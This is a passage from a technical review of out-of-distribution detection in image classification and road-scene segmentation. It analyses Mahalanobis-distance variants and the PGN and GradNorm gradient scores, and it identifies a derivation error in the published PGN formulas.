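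That conclusion is too strong for a test on one small classifier. The attacker's objective included the distance but not the perturbation step, which was very useful in detecting these images. The attacker also generated noise, but an attack on a road detector would more likely alter a real object to make it score as familiar.

### What remains in the pixel version

Every location in a segmentation network has its own feature vector, so the distance carries over easily. In the supplement to their benchmark, Chan and colleagues define the score at pixel $z$ as

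$$s_z(x) = \min_c\, (h_z(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1} (h_z(x)-\mu_c)$$

where $h_z(x)$ is the feature vector just before the last layer. The formula contains neither the perturbation nor the layer sum. The pixel version therefore corresponds to the 54.5% row of the ablation, not to the 96.4% that made the method well known.

Both additions are awkward to apply to individual pixels. A perturbation shared by all pixels has the same problem as in ODIN. For the layer sum, Lee and colleagues averaged each layer's activations over the whole image, which would lose an object's location. A pixel version would have to keep the full feature maps, bring them to a common resolution and find OOD pixels for fitting the weights.

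The formula also differs from the original in a less obvious way. The covariance $\Sigma_c$ has a class index, so each class gets its own matrix. This allows for classes stretched in different directions, but the distance no longer ranks inputs by density. With separate covariances, the Gaussian log-density is

$$-\tfrac12\, d_c(f) - \tfrac12 \log\det\Sigma_c + \text{constant}$$

and the score leaves out the middle term, which penalizes widely spread classes. Suppose a feature lies 1 unit from the mean of a class with variance 1, and 5 units from the mean of a class with variance 100. The squared distances are 1 and 0.25, so the second class sets the score, although the density is about seven times higher under the first. A varied class such as "building" could in this way give low scores to objects that don't belong to it. Whether this affects the benchmark results depends on whether the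 code follows the formula.

### What pixels do to the means and covariances

Pixel classes are very unequal in size, since a street scene has far more road than bicycle pixels. Müller and Hein point out that the shared covariance is an average of the class covariances weighted by class size. Suppose there are 100 road pixels for every bicycle pixel, and in one direction the variance is 1 for road and 25 for bicycles. The shared variance is then (100 × 1 + 25)/101, or about 1.24. On average, that direction adds about 0.8 to a road pixel's squared distance but 20 to a bicycle pixel's, so ordinary bicycles look out-of-distribution.

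Weighting the classes equally would raise the shared variance to 13 and lower the bicycle's figure to 1.9. But it would also lower the road's figure to 0.08, making the detector less sensitive to odd features on the road, where obstacles matter most. Using a separate covariance matrix for each class avoids this trade-off, but the matrices are harder to estimate for rare classes because, with 256 activations, each has 32,896 distinct entries.

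The number of pixels also overstates the amount of independent data, because neighbouring feature vectors come from overlapping parts of the image and usually from the same object. A single bus can supply 100,000 pixels, but it shows only one colour and one design. If a class has few distinct objects in the training set, its covariance mostly describes variation within those objects, and a new object of that class may fall far outside that range. Because neighbouring pixels are correlated, an unusual object from a known class also tends to score high over much of its area, producing a large false detection that the benchmark's size filter does not remove.

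At the border between two objects, a feature vector can mix features of both. If the squared distance between the means of car and road is 400, a feature vector halfway between them has a squared distance of 100 to each, even though nothing unknown is present. Border pixels in the training data reduce these distances by widening the covariance in the directions between classes, but this also makes the detector less sensitive in those directions.

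Mixing can also hide unknown objects. A feature that is half crate and half road lies half as far from the road mean as a pure crate feature, so its squared distance is only a quarter as large. Small or distant obstacles consist mostly of such border pixels.

### Which directions reveal unknown images?

Researchers have since examined why the distance works and proposed several repairs, but the results below all concern whole images.

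Kamoi and Kobayashi split the sum $\sum_i l_i^2/\lambda_i$ into two parts. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the nine directions with the largest variance explained about 70% of the total variance, and using them alone gave a classification accuracy of 94.1%. The other 503 directions gave an accuracy of only 20.5%. But for detecting SVHN images, those 503 directions reached an AUROC of 94.1%, as good as the full distance (93.9%), while the first nine reached 88.1%. The distance to the overall mean, which ignores classes, also reached 93.9%.

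This undermines the original justification, in which the distance was a by-product of a good classifier, because the signal came mainly from directions that are of little use for classification. Since ODIN relies on the classifier's confidence, Kamoi and Kobayashi expected the two methods to complement each other. On the same network, tuned on SVHN and tested on TinyImageNet, adding ODIN's score to the original distance raised the AUROC from 87.8% to 98.3%. But on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, adding ODIN's score to the class-free distance lowered the AUROC from 85.1% to 70.0%.

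SVHN's street numbers look very different from CIFAR photographs. The pattern reverses when the unknown images resemble the known ones. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) used CIFAR-100 as the known set and CIFAR-10 as the unknown set in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. Only the 120 directions with the largest variance separated the two sets, and the remaining directions mostly added noise.

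A simulation in 1,024 dimensions illustrates the problem. Unknown points differed from known ones in only one dimension, by eight standard deviations, which adds 64 to the squared distance on average. But the random contributions of the other dimensions have a combined standard deviation of about 45, so even this large difference gave an AUROC of only 83%.

Their repair, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance $d_0$ to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data without regard to class:

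$$s(f) = \min_c\, \big(d_c(f) - d_0(f)\big)$$

In a direction that does not distinguish the classes, the two distances are nearly equal and cancel. The AUROC rose to 100% in the simulation and from 74.9% to 81.0% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, just above the 80.1% of the maximum softmax probability. On a large pretrained transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the plain distance was already better, at 94.4% against 93.1%.

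The two findings have different implications for road scenes. A crate photographed by the same camera as the road around it seems closer to the second case, but neither experiment tested features from a segmentation network.

### Rescaling the features and comparing all the classes

Mahalanobis++, a fix by Müller and Hein, divides every feature vector by its length before computing the means, covariance and distance. They found that short feature vectors tended to get low OOD scores whether or not the image was known. Plain black or single-colour images often produce short vectors, which helps explain why the original distance sometimes missed them. With SwinV2-B, the original distance failed 10 of 17 tests on such simple artificial images, and the rescaled version failed none.

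With the detector set to accept 95% of known images, rescaling lowered the share of unknown images it wrongly accepted from 42.5% to 34.9%, averaged across 44 ImageNet classifiers. Detection got worse for three of them. Two were transformers whose features already had well-behaved lengths, and the third was a standard ResNet-50, whose error rose from 49.5% to 52.0%.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, add information from the other classes. A known image usually lies close to one class mean and far from all the rest, so its distances vary a lot. An unknown image tends to be fairly far from every class, so its distances vary less. MahaVar therefore subtracts a multiple of this variance from the Mahalanobis++ score:

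$$s(f) = \min_c d_c(f) - \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c\big[d_c(f)\big]$$

On ImageNet, averaged over three networks, this raised the AUROC from 87.8% to 88.6% and lowered the share of unknown images accepted from 47.4% to 44.7%. The variance is useful only as a supplement, since it reached an AUROC of just 59.9% by itself. Using it also brings back a setting to tune, $\alpha$. The best value ranged from 0.05 to 0.1 depending on the network, and Kim and Yoon chose it on a validation set that included unknown images.

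The theoretical explanation assumes that the class means are all equally far apart, which may not fit street classes well. If the features of cars, trucks and buses lie close together, a truck pixel will be close to several class means instead of one. Its distances will then vary less, which will make it look more out-of-distribution than it is.

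## How does PGN compute a gradient score for every pixel at once?

PGN scores a pixel by how strongly a training step on that pixel alone would change the weights of the network's last layer. The score combines the softmax probabilities, which ODIN uses, with the feature vector, which the Mahalanobis distance uses.

### Why unfamiliar pixels might have large gradients

Training moves the weights until further steps bring little improvement and the average gradient over the training data is close to zero. Maag and Riedlinger infer that an accurate network has small gradients on images that resemble its training data, and they consider it plausible that out-of-distribution pixels produce large ones. In *Uncertainty estimates for semantic segmentation*, Küchler, Kröll and colleagues (2024) give the intuition that a large gradient means the weights would have to change a lot to fit the input.

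The first step of this argument has a gap, because gradients can average to zero without being individually small. If a weight's gradient is large and positive at ten pixels and equally large and negative at ten others, the average is still zero. The individual gradients are small because an accurate network gives the correct class a probability close to one at most familiar pixels, which makes both the loss and its gradient nearly zero there. The second step, about unknown pixels, is a conjecture that only experiments can test.

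### A million gradients without a million backward passes

As with ODIN's perturbation, computing a separate gradient for each pixel in the ordinary way would take one backward pass per pixel, on the order of a million per image. Maag and Riedlinger suspect that this apparent amount of computation is why nobody had applied gradient scores to segmentation before, although researchers had used them in image classification and object detection.

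A similar problem comes up in training, where a network processes many examples together and the software returns only their combined gradient. *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* (Goodfellow, 2015) describes an efficient way to get the norm of each example's gradient. For a layer that takes weighted sums, *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) gives the squared norm as the sum of the squared inputs multiplied by the sum of the squared gradients at the outputs.

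PGN uses the same kind of product for pixels. The last layer of a segmentation network is usually a 1-by-1 convolution, which computes the same weighted sums at every location from that location's feature vector alone. Each pixel therefore passes through the layer like a separate example.

Let $\psi^e$ be the $e$-th entry of a pixel's feature vector, and let $K_e^h$ be the weight that connects it to class $h$. Changing this weight slightly changes only the logit of class $h$, at a rate of $\psi^e$. By the chain rule, the gradient is

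$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial K_e^h} = S^h\,\psi^e$$

where $S^h$ is the rate at which the pixel's loss $L$ changes with the logit of class $h$. The full gradient is a matrix with one row per class and one column per feature, and every entry is a product of one number from the class vector $S$ and one from the feature vector $\psi$.

PGN measures the size of this matrix by its $p$-norm: raise the absolute value of every entry to the power $p$, add up the results and take the $p$-th root. Because every entry is a product, the sum splits in two:

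$$\Big(\sum_{h,e}|S^h\psi^e|^p\Big)^{1/p} = \Big(\sum_h |S^h|^p\Big)^{1/p}\Big(\sum_e|\psi^e|^p\Big)^{1/p} = \|S\|_p\,\|\psi\|_p$$

Take a class vector of (0.2, 0.1), a feature vector of (3, 4) and $p = 2$. The full matrix of their products has the entries 0.6, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4. The squares of these entries add up to 1.25, so its norm is 1.118. The two vectors have norms of 0.2236 and 5, which also multiply to 1.118.

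With 19 classes and 256 features, the matrix has 4,864 entries per pixel. Storing them for every pixel of a Cityscapes image would take about 40 gigabytes at four bytes each. The two vectors together have only 275 entries. The network computes the features and the probabilities in its forward pass, so the calculation needs no backward pass, and it is exact.

### Two stand-ins for the missing label

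The loss depends on a label, which is unknown at test time, so PGN uses an auxiliary label instead. Maag and Riedlinger propose two choices for this label.

PGN-oh treats the predicted class as the true one ("oh" stands for one-hot, a label with a one for a single class and zeros elsewhere). On familiar images this label is usually correct. PGN-uni uses a uniform label that gives each of the $C$ classes a weight of $1/C$. Since cross-entropy is linear in the label, the resulting gradient is the average of the gradients for all $C$ one-hot labels. Maag and Riedlinger expect this average to be large for an unknown object, because every class is about equally unlikely there.

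With $\pi_h$ for the softmax probability of class $h$ and $\hat c$ for the predicted class, the formulas that Maag and Riedlinger published are

$$\frac{\partial L^{oh}}{\partial K_e^h} = \pi_h\,(1-\delta_{h\hat c})\,\psi^e \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial L^{uni}}{\partial K_e^h} = \frac{C-1}{C}\,\pi_h\,\psi^e$$

where $\delta_{h\hat c}$ is 1 for the predicted class and 0 for all others. (The standard derivative of cross-entropy has $\pi_h - y_h$, with $y_h$ the label's weight for class $h$, where these formulas have $\pi_h(1-y_h)$.)

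PGN-oh drops the largest probability, takes the norm of the rest and multiplies it by the norm of the features. PGN-uni does the same with all the probabilities, then multiplies by a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. For a pixel with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, PGN-oh uses the class vector (0, 0.2, 0.1). With the features (3, 4) and $p = 2$, its score is 1.118, as in the example above. The PGN-uni score is 2/3 × 0.735 × 5, or 2.45.

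### What p does

The exponent $p$ controls whether a few large entries or many small ones dominate the norm. Its effect is greatest with the uniform label, as these norms of the three class probabilities show.

| Probabilities | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 1$ | $p = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident: 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.95 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Undecided: 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3 | 1 | 0.58 |

An undecided pixel gets a larger norm than a confident one when $p$ is below 1, as an OOD score requires, but a smaller norm when $p$ is above 1. With PGN-oh, the undecided pixel has the larger norm at every $p$, because the largest probability is removed and only the remaining probability contributes.

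The exponent $p$ also applies to the features. At $p = 2$, the vectors (5, 0) and (3, 4) both have norm 5. At $p = 0.5$, their norms are 5 and 13.9, so a small $p$ gives more weight to pixels where many features are active at once.

For $p < 1$ the result is not strictly a norm, but it can still be used to rank pixels, and the factorisation still holds. Maag and Riedlinger tried $p$ values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 1 and 2, and used PGN-uni with $p = 0.5$ for their main comparison on unknown objects.

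### Deeper layers

The last layer must be a convolution, but it can be larger than 1-by-1. With a 3-by-3 convolution, the features of nine neighbouring locations replace the single feature vector, and the gradient is still a product.

The same is true of the second-to-last layer in DeepLabv3+, the segmentation network that Maag and Riedlinger tested. This layer is a 3-by-3 convolution, and a pixel's logits depend on the layer's output at only one location. The pixel's gradient for this layer is therefore a vector over the output channels multiplied by a 3-by-3 patch of the layer's inputs. The standard "unfold" operation collects these patches for all pixels at once.

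The simple product no longer works one layer further down, because the pixel's logits depend on nine locations of that layer's output. All nine are computed with the same weights, so the gradient is a sum of nine products. For $p = 2$, the norm of such a sum can still be calculated from the inner products between all pairs of locations, but this takes much more memory when there are many locations.

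Using gradients from a layer before the last one never improved detection. With PGN-oh and $p = 2$, gradients from the second-to-last layer worked about as well as those from the last layer for detecting wrong predictions. They were far worse for detecting unknown objects, and with the uniform label they were sometimes no better than chance.

### Finding wrong predictions on Cityscapes

Maag and Riedlinger first tested whether the scores reveal errors on familiar scenes. They ran two versions of DeepLabv3+ on the 500 validation images of Cityscapes. One version uses WideResNet38 as its backbone, the part of the network that extracts features, and the other uses SEResNeXt50. The heatmaps were bright mainly along the borders between segments, and also at some wrong predictions in the far distance.

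Two measures compare the scores pixel by pixel, and lower is better for both. The area under the sparsification error curve (AuSE) tests how well the scores rank pixels by uncertainty. It removes the most uncertain pixels step by step and plots the average error of the rest, measured by the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label. An ideal ranking would remove the pixels with the largest errors first, and the AuSE is the area between the actual and ideal curves. The expected calibration error (ECE) tests whether the scores can serve as probabilities. For example, 90% of the pixels with a confidence of 90% should be correct.

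| Method | AuSE, WideResNet | AuSE, SEResNeXt | ECE, WideResNet | ECE, SEResNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGN-oh, $p = 2$ | 0.0268 | 0.0365 | 0.0019 | 0.0039 |
| Maximum softmax | 0.0277 | 0.0327 | 0.0017 | 0.0032 |
| Entropy | 0.0642 | 0.0623 | 0.0063 | 0.0066 |
| Ensemble | 0.4543 | 0.0482 | 0.0173 | 0.0279 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.7056 | 0.5867 | 0.0444 | 0.0091 |

PGN-oh was much better than both an ensemble, which is a group of separately trained networks, and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times while randomly switching off some of its activations. This is partly because Maag and Riedlinger scored the ensemble and dropout with mutual information, which measures how much the networks or runs disagree. If they all give two classes a probability of 50% each, the mutual information is zero, even though the prediction is likely to be wrong about half the time.

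The maximum softmax probability is the stronger baseline, and it was slightly better than PGN-oh in three of the four columns. Maag and Riedlinger acknowledge that for single pixels their method is "merely on-par" with other uncertainty measures. The ECE comparison is rough because a gradient norm is not a probability. To get values between 0 and 1, they divided every score by the highest one in the test data, so a single extreme pixel sets the scale.

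PGN-uni's results were consistent with the table of norms above. With WideResNet, its AuSE was 0.078 at $p = 0.1$ but 0.810 at $p = 2$, where confident pixels tend to get the larger class norm.

Other methods also struggle to find errors at single pixels. Rey, Mnih and colleagues (2025) tested entropy, maximum softmax, ensembles and other measures, but not PGN, on satellite images in *Uncertainty evaluation of segmentation models for Earth observation*. These measures had limited success in finding misclassified pixels and were much better at identifying badly segmented images.

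### Finding wrong segments

Averaging over larger areas also helped PGN. A segment is a connected region with the same predicted class. MetaSeg, an earlier method, describes each segment by its size and by averages of softmax measures such as entropy. It then trains a small model to predict whether the segment overlaps at all with a true region of its class, and to estimate the segment's intersection over union (IoU). The component-level F1 is also based on this kind of overlap ratio.

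Maag and Riedlinger built similar features from the gradient norms. They computed the mean and variance over the whole segment, its interior and its boundary, for both auxiliary labels and all five values of $p$, and fed these statistics to linear models. These features alone did better than MetaSeg in three of four comparisons. In the fourth, detecting wrong segments with SEResNeXt, they were 0.41 percentage points behind. Combining the two sets of features gave the best results. With WideResNet, the combination reached an AUROC of 93.31% for detecting wrong segments. Combining the features improved on MetaSeg by up to 1.02 points in this task and by up to 3.98 points in $R^2$, the share of the variation in IoU that the model explains.

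Maag and Riedlinger conclude that gradients contain information that the softmax output partly lacks. The norm of the features is new information, but the gradient features also include many new functions of the softmax probabilities, which a linear model can't construct from entropy and the other MetaSeg features. Some of the gain may come from these functions, and the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the norm.

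The WideResNet results also need caution because the network may have seen some of the validation images in training, which would make its scores on them a poorer guide to new scenes. Its average IoU over all classes on those images was 90.58%, while Marschall and Maag (2024), in *Multi-Scale Foreground-Background Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, give 86.4% as the leading result on the Cityscapes test set at the time. The two sets contain different images, but such a high figure for an older network suggests some overlap with its training data. The SEResNeXt network's IoU of 80.76% raises no such suspicion, and its results were weaker. With the best single choice of label and $p$ for the last layer, its AUROC was 87.7%, compared with 92.0% for WideResNet.

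### Later work with pixel-wise gradients

Küchler and colleagues applied PGN-oh with $p = 2$ to photos of damaged cars that customers send to insurers. Their network divides a car into 70 body parts, and reflections or dirt can make it predict parts that aren't there. They averaged the gradient norm and three softmax measures over each segment, added the segment's size and predicted class, and trained a set of decision trees to recognize bad segments. The trees reached an AUROC of 91.5%.

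Removing the segments that the trees predicted to be bad raised the average IoU from 0.50 to 0.66. The number of wrongly reported parts per image fell from 6.3 to 1.4, while the number of correctly reported parts fell only from 11.2 to 10.6. Küchler and colleagues didn't test the whole system without the gradient norm, so it is unknown how much PGN contributed to these improvements. Size and predicted class did matter, since the AUROC fell to 89.0% without them.

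*Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025) uses gradients for a related task, in which a network estimates the distance to the scene at every pixel of a single image. The method takes gradient maps from the network's decoder, the part that turns features back into a full-size picture. It keeps the largest value across the channels at each location, enlarges the map to the size of the image and rescales the values to between 0 and 1. Before they are enlarged, these maps have a lower resolution than the image, whereas PGN calculates a gradient norm for each pixel's own loss.

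Maag's later work uses PGN as a baseline but computes its scores differently. Marschall and Maag cut the image into patches of several sizes and run a network on the patches to separate foreground from background without using classes. For scenes that resemble Cityscapes, they multiply the result by the softmax entropy rather than by a gradient norm.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Brosch, Eldesokey and colleagues, including Maag, 2026) trains the network to output an amount of evidence for each class instead of a probability. The uncertainty is $C/(C+E)$, where $C$ is the number of classes and $E$ is the total evidence. With 19 classes, it is 1 when there is no evidence and 0.1 when $E$ is 171. A pixel that resembles no class can therefore be uncertain even if one class has more evidence than the others, which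 softmax does not allow.

This method needs no gradients at test time, but it had a higher AuPRC than PGN on only one of four sets of unknown objects. It also requires retraining, which made the predicted labels much less accurate. With the type of loss that Brosch and colleagues chose for this comparison, DeepLabv3+ reached an average IoU of 51% to 63% on Cityscapes, depending on the settings, compared with 80% after ordinary training.

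## Does the gradient itself carry the signal?

PGN-uni and an older detector called GradNorm both use a uniform label and take the norm of the loss gradient at the last layer. PGN-uni treats a large norm as a sign that a pixel is out-of-distribution, whereas GradNorm treats it as a sign that an image is in-distribution.

Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, tested GradNorm on image classifiers. With a ResNet trained on ImageNet, it reached an average AUROC of 86.3% across four sets of unknown images, compared with 82.6% for ODIN, 79.3% for the maximum softmax probability and 62.0% for the Mahalanobis distance. They reason that the network's prediction for a known image is confident, so the gradient that would push it towards a uniform prediction is large. Maag and Riedlinger expected larger gradients for unknown inputs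 instead. A short derivation shows which expectation is right.

### Deriving the gradient

Let $z_k$ be the logits of a pixel, $\pi_k$ its softmax probabilities and $y_k$ the weights of the label. By the definition of softmax, $\log \pi_j = z_j - \log\sum_i e^{z_i}$. Because the label's weights sum to one, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -\sum_j y_j \log \pi_j = -\sum_j y_j z_j + \log\sum_i e^{z_i}$$

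The first term changes with $z_k$ at a rate of $-y_k$. The second changes at a rate of $e^{z_k}/\sum_i e^{z_i}$, which is $\pi_k$. The gradient is therefore

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \pi_k - y_k$$

Huang and colleagues derive the same result for the uniform label. Maag and Riedlinger have $\pi_k(1-y_k)$ instead because of an error in the softmax derivative in their appendix. The correct derivative of $\pi_j$ with respect to $z_k$ is $\pi_j(\delta_{jk}-\pi_k)$, where $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j=k$ and 0 otherwise. The appendix gives $\pi_j\pi_k(\delta_{jk}-1)$. Its second-to-last line contains the sum $\sum_k \pi_k \nabla z_j$, which equals $\nabla z_j$ because the probabilities sum to one. The last line keeps only the term with $k=j$, which leaves an extra factor of $\pi_j$. If that formula were right, raising a class's logit would not change that class's probability.

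A uniform prediction provides another check on the formulas. With the uniform label, the loss is at its minimum there, so the gradient must be zero. The correct formula gives $1/C - 1/C = 0$ for every class, but with an exponent below 1, the published formula gives its largest class factor at this point.

The intuition behind PGN-uni fails for the same reason. When a pixel's predicted class probabilities are nearly uniform, the gradient for each one-hot label is large, but these gradients push the logits in different directions and cancel when averaged.

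The table compares the two formulas for three classes, using the uniform label and $p = 0.5$. It leaves out the feature norm, which is the same in both.

| Class probabilities | Published formula | True gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.30 | 3.30 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 1.99 | 0.39 |

For the confident pixel, the true gradient has the entries 0.567, −0.283 and −0.283. The square roots of their absolute values add up to 1.817, and squaring that gives 3.30. Using the true gradient ranks the confident pixel above the undecided one, which is the reverse of the published formula's ranking. GradNorm's direction is therefore correct for the gradient that both methods are meant to measure.

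The slip matters much less for PGN-oh. With the predicted class as the label, the true gradient's entry for that class is $\pi_{\hat c} - 1$, while the published formula has zero there. The other entries agree. For the two pixels in the table, the published formula gives 0.20 and 1.20, and the true gradient gives 0.58 and 3.50, so both put the pixels in the same order. At $p = 1$ the true value is always twice the published one. At other exponents, the two formulas can order pixels differently if the pixels' remaining probability is spread differently over the other classes. Huang and colleagues also found that known images have smaller gradients than unknown ones when the predicted class is the label.

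Papers still disagree about whether GradNorm is larger for known or OOD inputs. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) correctly states that known inputs have larger gradients. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), which uses GradNorm as a baseline, states that OOD samples tend to have the larger norms.

### Which formula produced the PGN results?

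Maag and Riedlinger's results strongly suggest that their code follows the published formula. On Cityscapes, PGN-uni with $p = 0.1$ ranked pixels well by uncertainty. The class factor of the true gradient is larger for confidently classified pixels at every exponent, so it would have tended to rank the most reliable pixels as the most uncertain.

The results on unknown objects also support this. At $p = 0.1$, PGN-oh and PGN-uni differed by at most 2.4 percentage points in AuPRC across four test sets and two networks. We would expect them to be this close under the published formulas, because their class vectors differ only in whether they include the predicted class, which is one of 19 entries. With the true gradients, one version would give higher scores to undecided pixels and the other to confident ones.

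The benchmark results for PGN are therefore valid for the score that was computed, but with the uniform label that score is not a gradient norm. The conference version of Maag and Riedlinger's paper repeats the formulas but omits the derivation.

### PGN-uni as entropy times feature norm

The published score measures something simple. The Rényi entropy of order $\alpha$ generalizes the softmax entropy, which is the limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1:

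$$H_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_k \pi_k^\alpha$$

Lower orders give more weight to unlikely classes. At $p = 0.5$ the class factor of PGN-uni is $\big(\sum_k\sqrt{\pi_k}\big)^2$, which is exactly $e^{H_{1/2}}$. It is 1 for a pixel whose class is certain and rises to the number of classes, 19 on Cityscapes, for a uniform prediction. More generally,

$$\log(\text{PGN-uni}) = \frac{1-p}{p}\,H_p + \log\|\psi\|_p + \text{constant}$$

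where $\psi$ is the feature vector. The exponent $p$ therefore controls how much the entropy counts relative to the feature norm. At $p = 1$, the entropy drops out altogether and only the feature norm is left.

Maag and Riedlinger's ablation over $p$ can be read as a test of this formula. Each cell gives the AuPRC of PGN-uni in percent, first with WideResNet and then with SEResNeXt.

| $p$ | Weight of entropy | LostAndFound | Fishyscapes LostAndFound | RoadObstacle21 | RoadAnomaly21 |
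|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 47.1 / 64.7 | 23.0 / 20.6 | 7.2 / 3.2 | 27.6 / 35.6 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 64.8 / 75.0 | 28.3 / 24.1 | 14.4 / 6.1 | 33.7 / 41.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 69.3 / 73.8 | 26.9 / 22.6 | 16.5 / 7.4 | 36.7 / 42.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 57.7 / 42.0 | 0.8 / 0.6 | 8.0 / 11.2 | 45.2 / 47.4 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 8.1 / 5.8 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 3.4 / 9.2 | 29.2 / 35.0 |

At $p = 2$, where confident pixels get the larger class factor, the FPR95 was between 97.7% and 100% on all four sets, worse than the 95% expected from a random score. But the AuPRC on LostAndFound was about ten times the chance level with WideResNet. Some unknown pixels probably combine strong features with a confident wrong label and so rank near the top, while many others rank at the bottom. PGN-oh showed no such reversal because its class factor is larger for undecided pixels at every exponent. At $p = 2$, its FPR95 on LostAndFound was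 30.6% with WideResNet.

A very small $p$ causes a different problem, because the score then depends heavily on how close to zero the probabilities of the least likely classes are. At $p = 0.1$, a class with a probability of one in a million still contributes 0.25 to the sum, while a class with a probability of 1 contributes 1. This sensitivity may be why the middle values of $p$ did better on most of the sets.

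The row for $p = 1$ is the most informative because it isolates the feature norm. This exponent gave the highest AuPRC on RoadAnomaly21 for both networks. On LostAndFound, its AuPRC was far above the chance level of 0.8%, but it was close to chance on Fishyscapes LostAndFound, where the evaluation includes the background as well as the road. A plausible explanation is that plain road activates the features only weakly, while cars, buildings and unknown objects all activate them strongly. The feature norm would then separate objects from road better than unknown objects from known ones. This cannot fully explain the results, since the evaluation on RoadAnomaly21 also includes the background, although the unknown objects there are much larger.

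PGN-oh with $p = 1$ is the only setting in the ablation that ranks pixels exactly as a true gradient norm would, but with WideResNet it was clearly weaker than PGN-oh with $p = 0.5$ on two datasets. AuPRC with $p = 1$ was 44.3% on LostAndFound and 10.1% on Fishyscapes LostAndFound, compared with 64.9% and 22.8% with $p = 0.5$.

Using the true gradient in PGN-uni would not obviously improve it. The score would have to be reversed, as in GradNorm, so that a small norm means OOD. But on all four road sets, unknown pixels tended to have a larger feature norm than known ones, so the feature norm would make them look more familiar and counteract the class factor. The slip may have helped, because it produced a score in which both factors rise for unknown objects.

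### Does GradNorm need the gradient?

Like PGN, GradNorm splits into two factors. With $h$ for the feature vector and $T$ for the temperature, the score of Huang and colleagues is

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\,\|h\|_1\,\sum_{k}\Big|\pi_k - \frac{1}{C}\Big|$$

The sum measures how far the prediction is from a uniform distribution, and equals twice the total variation distance between the two. Huang and colleagues tested the parts separately on ImageNet. The feature norm had an AUROC of 74.7%, the output term 81.7% and their product 86.3%. They conclude that the gradient is useful because it combines information from the features and the output.

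Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, accept the factorisation but draw a different conclusion. If the score is a product of two quantities from the forward pass, the gradient may be only a roundabout way of finding it, and another product might work better. To show that GradNorm's choice of gradient is not special, they built a second gradient score, ExGrad. GradNorm averages the gradients over all labels and then takes the norm. ExGrad takes the norm of the gradient for each label first, and then averages these norms using the network's own class probabilities as weights. For the last layer this gives

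$$\frac{2}{T}\,\|h\|_1\sum_k \pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

The sum in ExGrad's output term is large for undecided predictions, whereas the sum in GradNorm's is small for them. Both methods average the same gradients in reasonable ways, so the meaning of the output term depends on how the average is taken.

Igoe and colleagues compared these scores on six pairs made from three sets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN and CIFAR-10. They also ran the ImageNet tests. Energy is the logarithm of $\sum_k e^{z_k}$, so unlike softmax, it changes when all the logits rise or fall together. The table gives average AUROC.

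| Score | Small images | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GradNorm's output term alone | 93.5% | 81.6% |
| GradNorm, last layer | 90.6% | 86.4% |
| ExGrad, last layer | 92.5% | 69.4% |
| Energy alone | 91.0% | 82.7% |
| Feature norm × energy | 89.6% | 87.9% |

On small images, the output term alone did better on average than GradNorm, which combines it with the feature norm, but the results varied widely between dataset pairs. With CIFAR-10 known and SVHN unknown, GradNorm reached 99.5% and the output term 94.8%. With SVHN known and MNIST unknown, GradNorm fell to 73.5% while the output term reached 81.1%. On ImageNet the feature norm clearly helped, so the small-image result doesn't show that output scores are enough in general.

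The ImageNet results are also the better evidence against the gradient. The product of feature norm and energy, which does not come from GradNorm's gradient, beat GradNorm on all four unknown sets. Changing the feature norm's exponent to 0.3 raised the product's average to 91.7%, but Igoe and colleagues chose that exponent on the test data and acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

For the last layer, algebra alone shows that the gradient adds no information to the forward pass. The gradient matrix is the product of the feature vector and a class vector, so any score computed from it is a function of quantities that the forward pass already provides. Working from the gradient can still lead to a useful way to combine them.

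### Do gradients from deeper layers add anything?

That argument does not cover gradients from the rest of the network. Jinsol Lee and Ghassan AlRegib proposed in 2020 that a large gradient means the network has not learned enough features to represent the input. Igoe and colleagues call this the feature-extraction hypothesis. Most of a network extracts features, so the hypothesis suggests that gradients over all layers should detect unknown inputs better than those of the last layer. Huang and colleagues found the reverse on ImageNet, where GradNorm scored 86.3% with the last layer and 81.1% with all the parameters.

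Igoe and colleagues pointed out that when the loss in such a test involves only one image, the network can lower it by changing its output for that image, without learning any features that work for others. They therefore added one known training image per class to the loss. The network could then fit all the images only by learning a proper mapping from images to classes. On the small images, this score averaged 92.5% using the last layer and 78.7% using all layers. They concluded that the hypothesis does not explain why gradient scores work.

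The large gap in the averages comes from a single network, the one trained on CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-10 as the known set, the all-layer version did no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 50% against both unknown sets. On the other four pairs of datasets, the two versions were within 2.5 percentage points of each other, and the last-layer version was ahead on three.

Using one norm for the whole network may also hide useful information. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) reports that gradient norms in generative models differ between layers by orders of magnitude, so a few layers dominate the total. The norms of different layers were also not strongly correlated, which suggests keeping them separate. If classifiers behave similarly, the gradients of deeper layers may be informative even when a single norm over all layers performs poorly.

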